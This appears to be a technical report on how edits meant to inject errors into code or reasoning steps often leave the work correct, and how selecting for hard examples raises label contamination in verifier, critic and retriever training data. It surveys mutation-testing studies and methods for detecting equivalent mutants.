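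Some of the equivalent mutants were deliberate. In the games that used ByteVector and HSLColor, the classes with the highest rates of equivalent mutants, players were asked whether they meant each mutant to be equivalent. Of the mutants that really were equivalent, players said they had intended 64% for ByteVector and 54% for HSLColor. They had expected another 20% and 42% to be killable. These accidental equivalents make up about 3% of all ByteVector mutants and 5.5% of all HSLColor mutants. They are more like failed injected errors than the deliberate equivalents are, because a model told to inject an error isn't trying to write a harmless edit.

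The study also gives reason to be wary of human judgements of equivalence. In equivalence duels, players conceded 1,000 times that their own mutant was equivalent, and they were wrong in 658 of those cases.

That figure probably makes the players look worse than they were. IntHashMap accounts for 379 of the wrong concessions, and about half of the concessions were wrong when it is excluded. The game also stops a challenged player from submitting new mutants until the duel is over, so conceding may have been the quickest way to get back to playing. When players stated their intentions for their own mutants, they were right 88% of the time.

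Even fairly good judges can badly overestimate the equivalence rate when it is low. Straubinger and colleagues cite an older experiment on four Cobol programs, in which competent programmers misjudged 12% of the killable mutants and 33% of the equivalent ones. Judges with those error rates who looked at 1,000 mutants, 50 of them equivalent, would correctly recognise about 33 of the equivalent mutants but also call 114 of the 950 killable ones equivalent. They would estimate the equivalence rate at nearly 15%, when the true rate was 5%. Running the tests first helps a lot because it removes most of the killable mutants before anyone judges them.

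### Mutants written by language models

Models seem to produce equivalent mutants more often than rule-based tools do. Wang and colleagues tested eleven combinations of model and prompting method and found equivalence rates from 3.1% to 10.6%. The average was 4.7%, compared with 1.1% for the two rule-based tools. The highest rate came from StarChat-β, a small model from 2023, while GPT-4o's rates ranged from 3.1% to 4.2%. Two researchers judged each mutant independently, and their agreement was high.

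These rates exclude mutants that were identical to the original code or to another mutant, which made up between 4.5% and 37.1% of those generated, depending on the model and method. Comparing the text is enough to remove them, but a pipeline that skipped this step could train a verifier on the original program with the label "incorrect".

*LLMorpheus* (2024) describes a tool that removes a piece of JavaScript code and asks a model for a buggy replacement, along with an explanation of why the behaviour would change. In the main experiment, CodeLlama 34B wrote 6,712 mutants for 13 software packages, and 47% survived the tests. Two researchers examined up to 50 survivors from each package and judged 105 of 517, or 20%, to be equivalent to the original code, even though the model had been asked to explain how each edit would change the behaviour. They judged only 5 of 430 survivors from StrykerJS,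 a conventional tool, to be equivalent.

The 20% figure is not representative of all survivors, because a package with 1,792 survivors and one with 75 each contributed 50 to the sample. Weighting each package by its number of survivors lowers the share to about 9% of survivors, or 4% of all mutants. This is a rough estimate, because more than half of the survivors came from one package, in which only 2 of the 50 sampled were equivalent. Still, the 4% is close to the 3.1% and 4.2% that Wang and colleagues measured when they adapted the same method to Java and used newer models.

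Meta's system, ACH, produces equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code, at a much higher rate. It asks Llama 3.1 70B to plant privacy bugs in Kotlin classes and looks for mutants that the existing tests miss. Of 31,677 mutants, 9,095 compiled and passed the tests, and a quarter of those were identical to the original code. Foster and colleagues examined 381 mutants that had passed the tests and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent.

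In 93 of the 381, the model had only added a misleading comment. In one comment, it described a bug it had supposedly introduced by leaving out a check, but the code was unchanged. The task may be part of the cause, since the system prompts the model to add a privacy bug even to code that has little to do with privacy.

The 36% is a share of the surviving mutants, so it doesn't directly measure how many of the other 22,582 are equivalent. Foster and colleagues also define equivalence narrowly. They count a mutant as different if it changes any intermediate value, even when the final output stays the same. Under the usual definition, the share would be the same or higher.

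For *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues asked 97 people, from beginners to experts, to judge 300 surviving mutants from three generators, with three labels per mutant. Of the 900 labels, 487 were "bug", 384 were "equivalent" and 29 were "unsure". A majority vote confirmed only 143 of the 300 mutants as bugs.

Wang and colleagues examined survivors from the same three generators and judged only 7% to 12% equivalent. Part of the gap comes from test coverage. Ibrahimzada and colleagues used only methods that the tests run, whereas many of the survivors in Wang's study were in code that no test reached. Excluding those raises the share to between 16% and 28%, still well below the 43% of labels that were "equivalent". The programs and models also differed, but some participants may have mistaken hard-to-find bugs for harmless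 edits, as the Code Defenders players did.

### What bug-generation pipelines throw away

Pipelines that make bugs for training data often report how many candidates were usable. SWE-smith, for example, plants bugs in Python projects to create practice tasks for coding agents. It keeps a bug only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, report how often each method of making bugs passed this check:

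| How SWE-smith makes the candidate | Candidates that break a test |
|---|---|
| A model edits a function to add a bug | 56.0% |
| A program makes random edits | 40.2% |
| A model rewrites a function from scratch | 35.0% |
| A model undoes an earlier change to the project | 33.8% |
| A program combines bugs that already passed the check | 96.9% |

The 44% of candidates that failed in the first row weren't necessarily all correct code. Yang and colleagues say candidates fail either because the tests don't cover the change or because the change causes no relevant problem, but they don't say how many fail for each reason. The pipeline also discards candidates that make the tests run for more than two minutes, and some of those could be serious bugs.

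The rate for functions rewritten from scratch is even less informative about how often attempts to introduce errors fail. The prompt for this method is only to implement the function, with no mention of bugs, so many of the rejected rewrites were presumably correct, as instructed.

Some of the random edits, such as reordering the methods in a class, often don't change how the program behaves, because method order usually doesn't matter in Python.

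SWE-smith keeps only bugs that make a test fail, so unless the test is unreliable, none of them is an equivalent mutant. The risk of mislabelling is greater in pipelines without such a check. If the model-edited functions were added to a verifier's training data unchecked, an unknown share of that 44% would be correct code labelled as buggy.

Hardware designers have the same difficulty interpreting undetected bugs. *BugGen* (2025) describes a system in which models plant bugs in the code that specifies a chip's circuits. The system's first attempt worked for 56.4% of the bug scenarios. Of the about 1,000 individual changes in the final collection, 104 were valid code but still passed the standard tests. *BugGen* treats these as blind spots in the tests, but a change that has no effect would also pass.

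### Injected errors in reasoning steps

Audits of injected reasoning errors seem to be rare, but Song and colleagues had people check part of PRMBench. Five volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, reviewed 10% of its problems and approved more than 92% of the modifications. To be approved, a modified solution had to look like something a solver might write, be wrong, and contain the intended type of error. The remaining 8% or so could have failed on any of these points, so if the volunteers judged accurately, that figure is an upper limit on the share of modified solutions that contained no error.

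The share of individual steps that are mislabelled could be higher. Modified solutions contain a little over two steps labelled as errors on average, and a solution can pass the check because one of them is a real error, even if another is correct. In the cosine problem, for example, only two of the eight steps labelled as errors contain a false equation. The volunteers may also have approved solutions whose only fault was a true but redundant step, because PRMBench counts redundancy as an error.

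Such volunteers may also make mistakes. Song and colleagues asked three people with similar qualifications to find the errors in a sample of 450 problems, and they scored 83.8 out of 100 against the benchmark's labels. Some of the disagreements were probably errors they missed, and others may have been faulty labels.

Perhaps 3% to 8% of manufactured errors in reasoning steps are actually correct when no one checks them. This is a guess, in line with the better figures for code and with the PRMBench check, and redundant steps could push the rate higher. At that rate, between about 2,200 and 5,900 of the 73,829 steps that Zeng and colleagues had a model corrupt would be correct but labelled as errors.

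### Which edits are risky

Across these studies, many of the harmless edits look exactly like common bugs, and whether such an edit is harmless depends on the surrounding code.

| Edit | Harmless example | Real error |
|---|---|---|
| Change a boundary comparison | `a > b` to `a >= b` when returning the larger integer | `age >= 18` to `age > 18` when checking for adults |
| Swap two operands | `3 + 5` to `5 + 3` | `3 - 5` to `5 - 3` |
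| Start a loop at 1 instead of 0 | adding up the numbers from 0 to 10 | reading every item in a list that starts at position 0 |
| Change a value | the program never uses the value again | the program uses it to calculate the answer |
| Reword a statement | "n is at most 3" to "n does not exceed 3" | "n is at most 3" to "n is less than 3" |

Prompts for bug-writing models sometimes recommend these edits. SWE-smith's prompt suggests replacing `<=` with `<` and starting a loop at 1 instead of 0. One example in Wang and colleagues' prompt swaps the two inputs to an arithmetic operation. The example comes from a real bug, but the swap would have no effect if the operation were always addition or multiplication.

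Code Defenders players made other edits that did not affect the program's behaviour, such as adding 0.0 to a number or calling a function and ignoring the result. About 40% of the equivalent mutants in the *LLMorpheus* sample followed a few recurring patterns, including extra arguments and different ways of checking whether a value is missing. A filter could look for these patterns, but it would need to consider context, because some very similar edits change behaviour.

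Changing an unused value can be harmless in a program but still introduce an error in a written solution. If a program calculates 7 × 8 and never uses the result, changing the 8 to a 9 doesn't affect its output. But if an edit changes "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 54" in a written solution, that step is false even if nothing later depends on it, so the label "incorrect" is right. The harmless equivalent in a written solution is a true but unnecessary statement.

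Rewording is probably a bigger risk in reasoning than in code. A program can strip out comments before comparing two versions of code, which is how Foster and colleagues decided to deal with misleading comments. A reasoning step has no separate comments to remove. Whether a rewording changes the claim can also depend on a fact stated several steps earlier or only in the original problem, such as n being an integer.

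## Why the hardest manufactured errors are the likeliest to be correct

Developers often prefer to train on errors that the current verifier misses, because a verifier learns little from errors it already catches. But a good verifier also passes edits that left the work correct. Selecting for difficulty therefore keeps this correct work along with the hard errors, and can turn a low share of mislabeled examples into a high one.

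### How selection raises the contamination rate

Let e be the share of edits that are still correct. Let s be the chance that a correct edit passes the filter, which here means that the verifier accepts it, and let m be the chance that a real error passes. A share es of all edits is correct and passes, and a share (1 − e)m is wrong and passes. The contamination rate among the selected edits is

es / (es + (1 − e)m).

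If s and m are equal, this is e, and the filter makes no difference. But any verifier that is better than chance accepts correct work more often than wrong work, so s is larger than m and contamination rises. The filter multiplies the ratio of correct edits to real errors by s/m.

In the Code Defenders games that Straubinger and colleagues studied, the filter is the students' tests. An equivalent mutant passes every test, so s is 1. Of the 1,628 surviving mutants, about 1,048 were equivalent and 580 were real errors that no test had caught. Those 580 are 3.4% of all non-equivalent mutants, so m is 0.034. With e at 0.0575, the formula gives a contamination rate of about 64%, eleven times the rate before selection. This illustrates the formula but doesn't test it, since the 5.75% itself comes from examining the survivors. Among the ten Java classes, the equivalent share of the survivors ranged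 from a little over 40% to 80%.

Two surviving mutants of the class Options show how similar a harmless change and a real bug can look. One takes the absolute value of a list position, which is harmless because the position is never negative there. The other checks whether a string contains a double hyphen instead of whether it starts with one. This is a real bug, but it shows up only when a string contains a double hyphen and doesn't start with one.

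Now replace the tests with a critic. Suppose that 6% of the edits are still correct and that the critic accepts 90% of those. Here is what happens to 1,000 edits if the critic misses 20% of real errors, and if it misses only 5%:

| Real errors the critic misses | Correct edits selected | Real errors selected | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54 of 60 | 188 of 940 | 22% |
| 5% | 54 of 60 | 47 of 940 | 53% |

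The better critic produces hard negatives with a higher share of wrong labels, because the same 54 correct edits get through but fewer real errors do. To get 1,000 hard negatives, a developer would need to make about 4,100 edits with the first critic and 9,900 with the second. About 220 of the 1,000 would be mislabelled with the first critic, and about 530 with the second.

Training a model to produce edits that the critic misses can make this worse, because it can also raise e, the share of generated edits that are correct. Suppose the model learns to reproduce the mix of edits that passed the critic the first time, of which 22% are correct. If its new edits go through the same critic, the contamination rate rises to about 56%.

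### BugLab, 2021

Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, built the preference for hard errors into training. Their system, BugLab, has two models. A selector picks a small rewrite to make in a Python function, and a detector tries to find and undo it. A rewrite can replace one variable with another, swap two arguments, or change an operator or a fixed value such as 0 or True.

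The two models take turns training. The selector proposes five rewrites of each function, and the detector trains on them and on the unchanged function. The selector then trains to choose whichever of the five the detector handled worst. The loop includes no check that a rewrite changes what the function does.

Allamanis and colleagues tested the detector on 2,374 real bugs from the history of Python packages, and on the same code after developers had fixed it. These are the results for one of their two model designs, a graph neural network:

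| Training errors | Real bugs located and repaired | Fixed code recognised as free of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of random rewrites | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| New random rewrites throughout training | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| Rewrites chosen by the selector | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| The same, with extra variation in the code | 26.4% | 32.6% |

The selector helped the detector repair more real bugs, but it also made the detector worse at recognising correct code. Harmless rewrites in the training data could cause this, but so could a general tendency to raise more alarms. The detector trained on a fixed set of random rewrites did worst on the corrected code. The selector also raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.108 to 0.160, so it's hard to argue that the hard rewrites did more harm than good.

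The extra variation in the last row came from changes that aren't supposed to affect behaviour, such as renaming variables. It made no difference to how well this design recognised fixed code, but it raised the recognition rate of the other design, a transformer, from 28.6% to 48.2%.

Allamanis and colleagues discuss harmless rewrites. In Python, `x.find(y)` returns the position of `y` in `x`, or −1 if `y` isn't there. It never returns less than −1, so `x.find(y) <= -1` and `x.find(y) == -1` are equivalent. The detector often suggested the second as a repair for the first. Allamanis and colleagues attribute this to the selector, which treats such changes as new bugs, and conclude that the rewrite rules need to exclude changes that preserve behaviour.

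They also ran their best detector on popular Python packages and examined 1,000 of its warnings. Only 19 were real bugs, so about 98% of the warnings were false alarms. Harmless rewrites probably explain only some of these. Popular packages contain few bugs of these kinds, so even a fairly good detector would raise mostly false alarms.

Most of the false alarms were about fixed values, many of which are settings, such as how many times to retry a network request. Changing two retries to one alters the program's behaviour but isn't necessarily wrong. Allamanis and colleagues suspect that many of the selector's changes to fixed values were like this.

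The selector's bugs became harder over time. A separate, fully trained detector correctly handled 64.2% of the bugs the selector made after half a day of training, and 60.5% of those it made six days later. Some of that drop could come from harmless rewrites, because they are counted as bugs and the detector is marked wrong for leaving them alone. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of the selector's bugs, compared with 11.9% of real ones. Such a swap is harmless in a function like `larger`, where the order of the arguments doesn't affect the result.

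### CriticGPT, 2024

For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They asked the contractors to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also updated the critic twice while collecting the data, so contractors worked first against ChatGPT and later against an early CriticGPT.

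One miss in three is a lenient rule, which helps to limit contamination. Take the weaker critic from the example above, which catches 80% of real errors and wrongly objects to 10% of correct edits, and suppose that its three attempts are independent:

| An edit is kept if the critic misses it in... | Correct edits kept | Real errors kept | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of three attempts | 60 of 60 | 459 of 940 | 12% |
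| a single attempt | 54 of 60 | 188 of 940 | 22% |
| all three attempts | 44 of 60 | 8 of 940 | 85% |

A critic tends to miss the same bugs repeatedly, so real attempts aren't independent and the actual differences would probably be smaller. Still, keeping only the edits that the critic never flags strongly favors edits that aren't errors.

As another safeguard, contractors had to explain each bug they planted as if they had found it in a code review. This should weed out many harmless edits, because someone who changes `>` to `>=` in `larger` will have trouble explaining what goes wrong. But it is weaker than a failing test. The model in the *LLMorpheus* experiment also had to explain its edits, and a fifth of the surviving mutants in the sample were still equivalent.

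McAleese and colleagues don't report how many planted bugs were harmless, but one of their experiments offers indirect evidence. They trained classifiers to recognise code that contractors had tampered with. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Many of the hardest cases therefore probably contained real bugs. The bugs the critics missed could have been harmless, or just too hard for them to catch.

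For code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the resulting critic, CriticGPT, to human contractors 63% of the time. It also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching this by scaling up ChatGPT alone would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training.

CriticGPT found problems in ChatGPT training answers, most of which didn't involve code, that a human had rated "flawless". When it flagged one of these answers, reviewers who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time.

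When critics made more claims, their critiques were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include a trivial complaint or a bug that didn't exist. To manage this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues searched over 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest total of a reward model's score and a bonus for each passage of code it criticised. A larger bonus gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know what balance would be best for training other models.

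CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did. People working with CriticGPT fell between CriticGPT alone and people alone, and their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. Correct edits mislabelled as bugs could encourage a critic to invent problems, because a rater who has been told that an edit is a bug will prefer critiques that complain about it. But they can't be the main cause here, because ChatGPT invented more problems without any training on planted bugs.

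### Hard negatives in document retrieval

People who build search systems have the same problem, even though nobody manufactures their negatives. A dense retriever is a model that turns questions and passages into lists of numbers, then finds the passages whose numbers best match the question's. It trains on passages that answer a question and passages that don't. For hard negatives, developers often take the passages that an existing retriever ranks highest, leaving out any that people have labelled as relevant.

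People label very few passages. MS MARCO, a widely used collection of questions from the Bing search engine, has 8.8 million passages but an average of only 1.1 labelled as relevant to each question. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) examined top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant. The rate for randomly chosen passages would be close to zero, because even if a question had 100 relevant passages, only one passage in 88,000 would be relevant.

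One question is how many kilohertz are in a megahertz. The second-ranked passage defines kilo as a thousand and mega as a million, and converts a number of megahertz to kilohertz. It answers the question, but without a label it would be used as a negative example in training.

Qu and colleagues measured the effect on a retriever. Their score averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten results, so 100 is perfect:

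| Negatives used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Passages belonging to other questions | 33.32 |
| Hard negatives, unchecked | 26.03 |
| Hard negatives, checked | 36.38 |

They checked the passages with a slower, more accurate model that processes the question and passage together, and kept only those it classified as irrelevant with high confidence. Checked hard negatives worked better than easy negatives, which worked much better than unchecked hard negatives.

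Unchecked hard negatives don't always harm training. *Condenser* (2021) reports that they improved several retrievers, including a standard one, and suggests that a better model had found better negatives. A high contamination rate therefore isn't enough to predict how much training will suffer.

The problem has outlasted these early systems. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to look for relevant passages among the negatives in seven datasets, then rechecked its findings with the more accurate GPT-4o. In MS MARCO, 326,301 of 485,823 training questions had at least one relevant passage among their negatives. That is 67%, although the paper's text gives 56%. In another dataset, the share of questions was about 3%. The share of individual negatives that were relevant is much lower, because an MS MARCO question has about 25 negatives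 and most of the affected questions had only one or two relevant ones.

Thakur and colleagues then compared three remedies. They scored retrievers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ranking relevant results nearer the top. One retriever averaged 0.508 over 16 datasets without any correction. Its average fell slightly to 0.506 when they discarded every affected question, but rose to 0.511 when they removed only the bad negatives and to 0.515 when they relabelled those negatives as relevant. The gains were larger on the seven datasets least like the training data, where relabelling raised the average from 0.425 to 0.445.

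The same remedy might work for verifiers. An edit that looks like an error but leaves the work correct could be a valuable example of correct work, if someone notices and corrects the label. But noticing is hard. On 670 question-passage pairs, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also made some clear mistakes, such as counting passages about other food magazines as relevant to a question about which of two named magazines is a food magazine.

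More recent papers still treat this as an open problem. *ARHN* (2026), which relabels hard negatives with open models, calls relevant passages among the negatives "a persistent source of noise". *RRRA* (2025) warns that applying one filter to every question can discard useful negatives and keep harmful ones, so it trains a small add-on model to estimate the chance that each negative is actually relevant.

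### Keeping the difficulty and proving the error

Hard errors are often the most instructive, which is a reason not to avoid this problem by training only on easy ones. Qu and colleagues got their best results from hard negatives after checking them. Richter and Wehrheim (2021), in *DeepMutants*, found a similar benefit for program bugs. They trained one detector on random operator changes and another on the harder kind of change that mutation testers use. On 284 examples of real operator bugs and their fixes, the first was right 53.9% of the time and the second 59.7%.

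Richter and Wehrheim also had a language model choose replacements that fit the surrounding code. This further raised the share of wrong-variable bugs that the detector located, from 18.5% to 32.5%. But a model that gets better at choosing plausible replacements also becomes more likely to choose the original code. Richter and Wehrheim prevented this by setting the probability of the original symbol to zero. A replacement can still leave the program's behavior unchanged, as when `<= -1` replaces `== -1` and the value is never below -1.

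A compromise is to use errors of medium difficulty. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, a method that chooses negatives neither too similar to the question nor too different from it. These negatives are more informative and less likely to be relevant passages. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies a similar idea to bugs for coding agents to repair. The model that plants the bugs gets the highest reward when agents rarely fix them, but it is penalised if they always or never do.

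A developer could use the same approach with a critic. Suppose the critic makes three independent attempts at each edit, as in the CriticGPT example, and the developer keeps only the edits it flags in one or two of them. That keeps 451 of the 940 real errors but only 16 of the 60 correct edits, which lowers the contamination rate from 6% to about 3%. However, it also discards the real errors that the critic never flags, and those may be the ones it most needs to be trained on.

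A better approach is to keep selecting for difficulty but require independent confirmation that each error is real. Suppose a second check confirms 80% of real errors and wrongly confirms 2% of correct edits. Of the 47 real errors and 54 correct edits that the better critic didn't flag, about 38 real errors and 1 correct edit would remain, so contamination would fall from 53% to about 3%. This works only if the second check doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the critic. Another language model with similar training might reject many of the hard errors for the same reasons the critic missed them.

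Juneja and colleagues build such a check into the rewards for their step-corrupting model. The model gets 1 point for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the PRM catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. To check whether the step is still correct, a program compares it with a reference solution on criteria such as similarity, the nouns and numbers in the step, and the order of operations. Models guided by the resulting PRM were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the strongest competing PRM.

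That program is independent of the PRM, but resemblance to a reference is an unreliable test of correctness. If the reference has "n is at most 3" and the new step is "n is less than 4", the numbers differ, so the program might mark the new step wrong. The model would then earn a point for a correct step that the PRM rightly accepted.

For code, tests give firmer proof that a planted error is real. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to plant bugs and another, the student, to repair them. As in SWE-smith, a bug must break tests that used to pass, but SWE-growth also requires other designated tests to keep passing. It assesses difficulty after these checks. If the student fails all four attempts at a repair, a stronger model makes four attempts, and the student learns from those repairs only if at least two succeed.

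In a preliminary experiment, the student failed every attempt on 47 of 63 bugs, and the stronger model fixed 17 of those 47 at least once. After three rounds of training, the student solved 31.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 27.7% before. A comparison system that also learned from the stronger model, but chose its training tasks less selectively, reached 29.9%. These models repair bugs rather than judge code, but a verifier's training data could use the same proof.

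The proof that an error is real needs to come from something other than the measure of difficulty. In Code Defenders, requiring proof from the same tests that the hard mutants survived would remove all the equivalent mutants, but it would also remove the 580 real errors until someone writes new tests that expose them.

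## How software testers detect equivalent mutants

After running the tests, a tester wants to know which surviving mutants no test could ever kill. No program can determine this for every mutant, but several methods can for some. A few prove that a mutant is equivalent, and the rest estimate whether it is.

Testers rate these methods by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged mutants that are equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent mutants that the method flags. A method that flags only mutants it has proved equivalent has perfect precision, but its recall may be very low.

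### Comparing compiled code

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. An optimising compiler also simplifies the program, for example by removing calculations whose results the program never uses. In 1979, Douglas Baldwin and Frederick Sayward pointed out that many equivalent mutants are either more optimised or less optimised versions of the original program. If an optimisation rule turns one program into the other, the two must be equivalent.

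Jeff Offutt and Michael Craft later built six kinds of optimisation rule into a tool for Fortran programs. According to Offutt and Pan (1994), in *Using Constraints to Detect Equivalent Mutants*, it found an average of 10% of the equivalent mutants in 15 programs. (Papadakis and colleagues give 45% for the same tool, but Offutt helped to build it, so the lower figure is probably right.)

Papadakis and colleagues found a much simpler way to use the same idea, which they call Trivial Compiler Equivalence. It needs no new analysis at all:

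1. Compile the original program with optimisation switched on.
2. Compile the mutant with the same settings.
3. Compare the two output files. If they are identical, mark the mutant as equivalent.

If a mutant compiles to the same instructions as the original program, the two are equivalent, because identical instructions do the same thing on every input. Compilers translate many equivalent programs into different instructions, so a mismatch doesn't show that the mutant behaves differently.

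Papadakis and colleagues tried this on 129,161 mutants of six open-source C programs, including the text editor Vim. The method identified 9,551 of them (7.4%) as equivalent to the original program and another 21% as duplicates of other mutants. The process took less than three seconds per mutant at the highest optimisation setting, nearly all of it spent compiling.

Recall was measured on 990 mutants that people had identified as equivalent by hand. The method found about 30% of them, with results for individual programs ranging from 9% to 100%. Optimisation matters a lot. In a program called Min, the method found none of the nine equivalent mutants without optimisation and all nine with it.

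The method performs much worse on Java, whose standard compiler does little optimising. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) examined 1,992 Java mutants by hand and found 215 equivalent ones. Comparing the compiler's output identified 7 of the 215. Adding Soot, a separate optimisation tool, raised that to 11, or 5%.

An earlier Java study had reported 54% recall with Soot. Kushigian and colleagues trace most of the gap to one mutation operator, which adds 1 to a variable or subtracts 1 from it. If a function ends with `return a`, changing this to `return a++` still returns the old value of `a`, and nothing reads the increased variable afterwards. Soot is good at detecting this, and the operator produced about 95% of the equivalents Soot found in the earlier study. Kushigian and colleagues used a mutation tool without that operator. In the Code Defenders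 games, where people wrote the mutants, compiler comparison with an extra optimisation step caught about 41% of the estimated equivalents. The method's recall therefore varies, and a developer would have to measure it on the language and kind of edit in question.

### Rules for familiar harmless changes

While labelling their mutants, Kushigian and colleagues noticed that the same harmless changes kept turning up. They wrote ten rules that recognise such changes from the surrounding code, and built them into a mutation tool so that it never generates the mutants in the first place. These are some of the changes that the rules cover:

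| Original | Mutant | Why nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| `i < 10` in a loop that counts up from 0 | `i != 10` | the loop stops when `i` reaches 10, so `i` never exceeds it |
| `size > 0` | `size != 0` | a size is never negative |
| `x + 0` | `x - 0` | both equal `x` |
| a variable starts at 0 | it starts at 1 | the program overwrites the value before reading it |

One rule covers changes to comparisons between −1 and the result of a Java text search. These are the Java version of the `x.find(y)` change that the BugLab selector treated as a bug.

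The rules caught 63 of the 215 equivalent mutants, or 29%. That rate may be slightly inflated, because Kushigian and colleagues wrote the rules after studying those same mutants, but the rules worked about as well on 12 projects they hadn't studied. On almost 1.2 million mutants from all 19 projects, the rules found 8,776 equivalents in a little over an hour of computing time. The Soot comparison found 2,124 in 2,938 hours, but 271 of those were ones the rules missed, so using both has some benefit.

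These rules don't strictly prove that a mutant is equivalent. The second row of the table, for example, assumes that a method called `size` behaves as Java's documentation requires, but a programmer could write one that returns −5. Kushigian and colleagues checked every mutant that the rules had removed from their labelled sample, and all of them were equivalent.

### Proving that no input reveals the change

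A test can kill a mutant only if it reaches the changed code, the change alters the program's internal state, and that difference carries through to the output. A tester can write each of these conditions as a mathematical constraint on the input. If no input satisfies all three, no test can kill the mutant, so it is equivalent.

Sometimes the first two conditions are enough. Take this piece of code:

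```
if x >= 0:
    total = total + x
```

A mutant replaces `x` with `abs(x)`, the absolute value of x, on the program's second line. The program reaches that line only if x is at least 0, but `abs(x)` differs from `x` only if x is below 0. No number meets both conditions, so the mutant is equivalent.

The function `larger`, which returns `a if a > b else b`, needs the third condition too. Here are the constraints for the `>=` mutant, and for the `<` mutant, which contains a real error:

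| Condition on the input | `>=` mutant | `<` mutant |
|---|---|---|
| The program reaches the comparison | always true | always true |
| The comparison gives a different result | a = b | a ≠ b |
| The function returns a different value | a ≠ b | a ≠ b |
| All three | impossible | any two unequal integers |

For the `>=` mutant, the comparison gives a different result from the original only when a and b are equal. One version then returns a and the other returns b, but these outputs differ only if a and b are unequal. No input can meet both conditions, so the mutant is equivalent. For the `<` mutant, some inputs meet both conditions, and any of them, such as a = 2 and b = 1, is a test that kills the mutant.

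Offutt and Pan built a tool on this principle for Fortran programs. It uses only the first two conditions, so it would not have detected that the `>=` mutant of `larger` is equivalent. It looks for contradictions in three fairly simple ways. It checks whether one constraint negates another, and whether two constraints put the same variable in ranges that don't overlap, such as x > 1 and x < 0. It can also split a constraint into easier ones. Suppose reaching a line requires x and y both to be negative, and the mutation matters only if x + y is positive. For the sum to be positive, x or y must be positive, and each possibility contradicts the requirement that both are negative.

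According to Papadakis and colleagues, these constraints detected an average of 47% of equivalent mutants, but the largest program tested had 29 lines. Larger programs produce more constraints, and whether constraints contradict each other is undecidable in general. Lists cause trouble even in short programs. Offutt and Pan's tool recorded that a constraint involved an item in a list, but not which item. "The first item is positive" and "the second item is negative" would therefore look contradictory, so the tool mostly ignored constraints on lists.

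The tester can also give the tool assumptions about the program, such as "this counter is always at least 1". These allow more proofs, but a false assumption can lead to a false proof. The proof for `larger` relies on one such assumption, that a and b are integers.

Symbolic execution is a more general way to get the constraints. A tool runs the program on symbols such as a and b instead of particular numbers, and records which inputs lead to each path through the code and what the program returns there. It does the same for the mutant, then uses a solver to look for an input that gives different results. The solver may find one, prove that there is none, or stop without an answer. Loops often cause trouble because each extra pass creates another path. If a tool stops after ten passes and finds no difference, it has shown only that the programs agree on inputs that need ten passes or fewer.

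In *Medusa*, Kushigian, Rawat and Just (2019) describe a solver-based framework that covers only the part of Java they could express as constraints. The 2024 study of Java mutants didn't compare against solvers, on the grounds that they don't scale to full programs or don't support all of Java.

The solver's most useful output for someone building training data is probably an input on which the programs differ, because that input can be added to the dataset along with the injected error.

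### Ranking mutants by their side effects

When testers can't prove whether a surviving mutant is equivalent, they may still be able to tell which survivors to examine first. David Schuler and Andreas Zeller proposed looking at coverage, meaning which parts of the program run during the tests. If a mutant passes every test but changes which parts of the program run, a better test could probably detect it. If coverage stays the same, the mutant is more likely to be equivalent.

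Both halves of this can go wrong. Suppose `larger` has each return on its own line:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

On the input 2, 2, the original runs the last line, while the `>=` mutant runs `return a`, so coverage changes even though the mutant is equivalent. Another mutant changes a program's check from `age >= 18` to `age > 18`. If no test uses the age 18, coverage stays the same and the mutant looks harmless, although it contains a bug.

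So testers can use coverage to decide which mutants to inspect first, but they still have to inspect them by hand. Schuler and Zeller reported that this took 15 minutes per mutant, according to Straubinger and colleagues. Kushigian and colleagues took five minutes on average, but over an hour for one mutant. At Meta, Foster and colleagues had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of 381 mutants, because most of the edits either introduced a blatant fault or obviously had no effect. At five minutes each, inspecting 10,000 surviving mutants would take more than 800 hours.

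### Detectors trained on labelled mutants

Another option is to show a model the original code and the mutant and have it predict whether they are equivalent. Shu and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on 3,302 pairs of Java methods and 1,088 pairs of C functions, using half the pairs for training and half for testing.

Some of the detectors that Shu and colleagues tested use small models trained on code. The model turns the original code and the mutant each into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses these numbers to decide whether the two are equivalent. These detectors worked best when the code model itself was trained further on labelled mutants (fine-tuning). Shu and colleagues also asked general language models whether the two pieces of code always give the same output.

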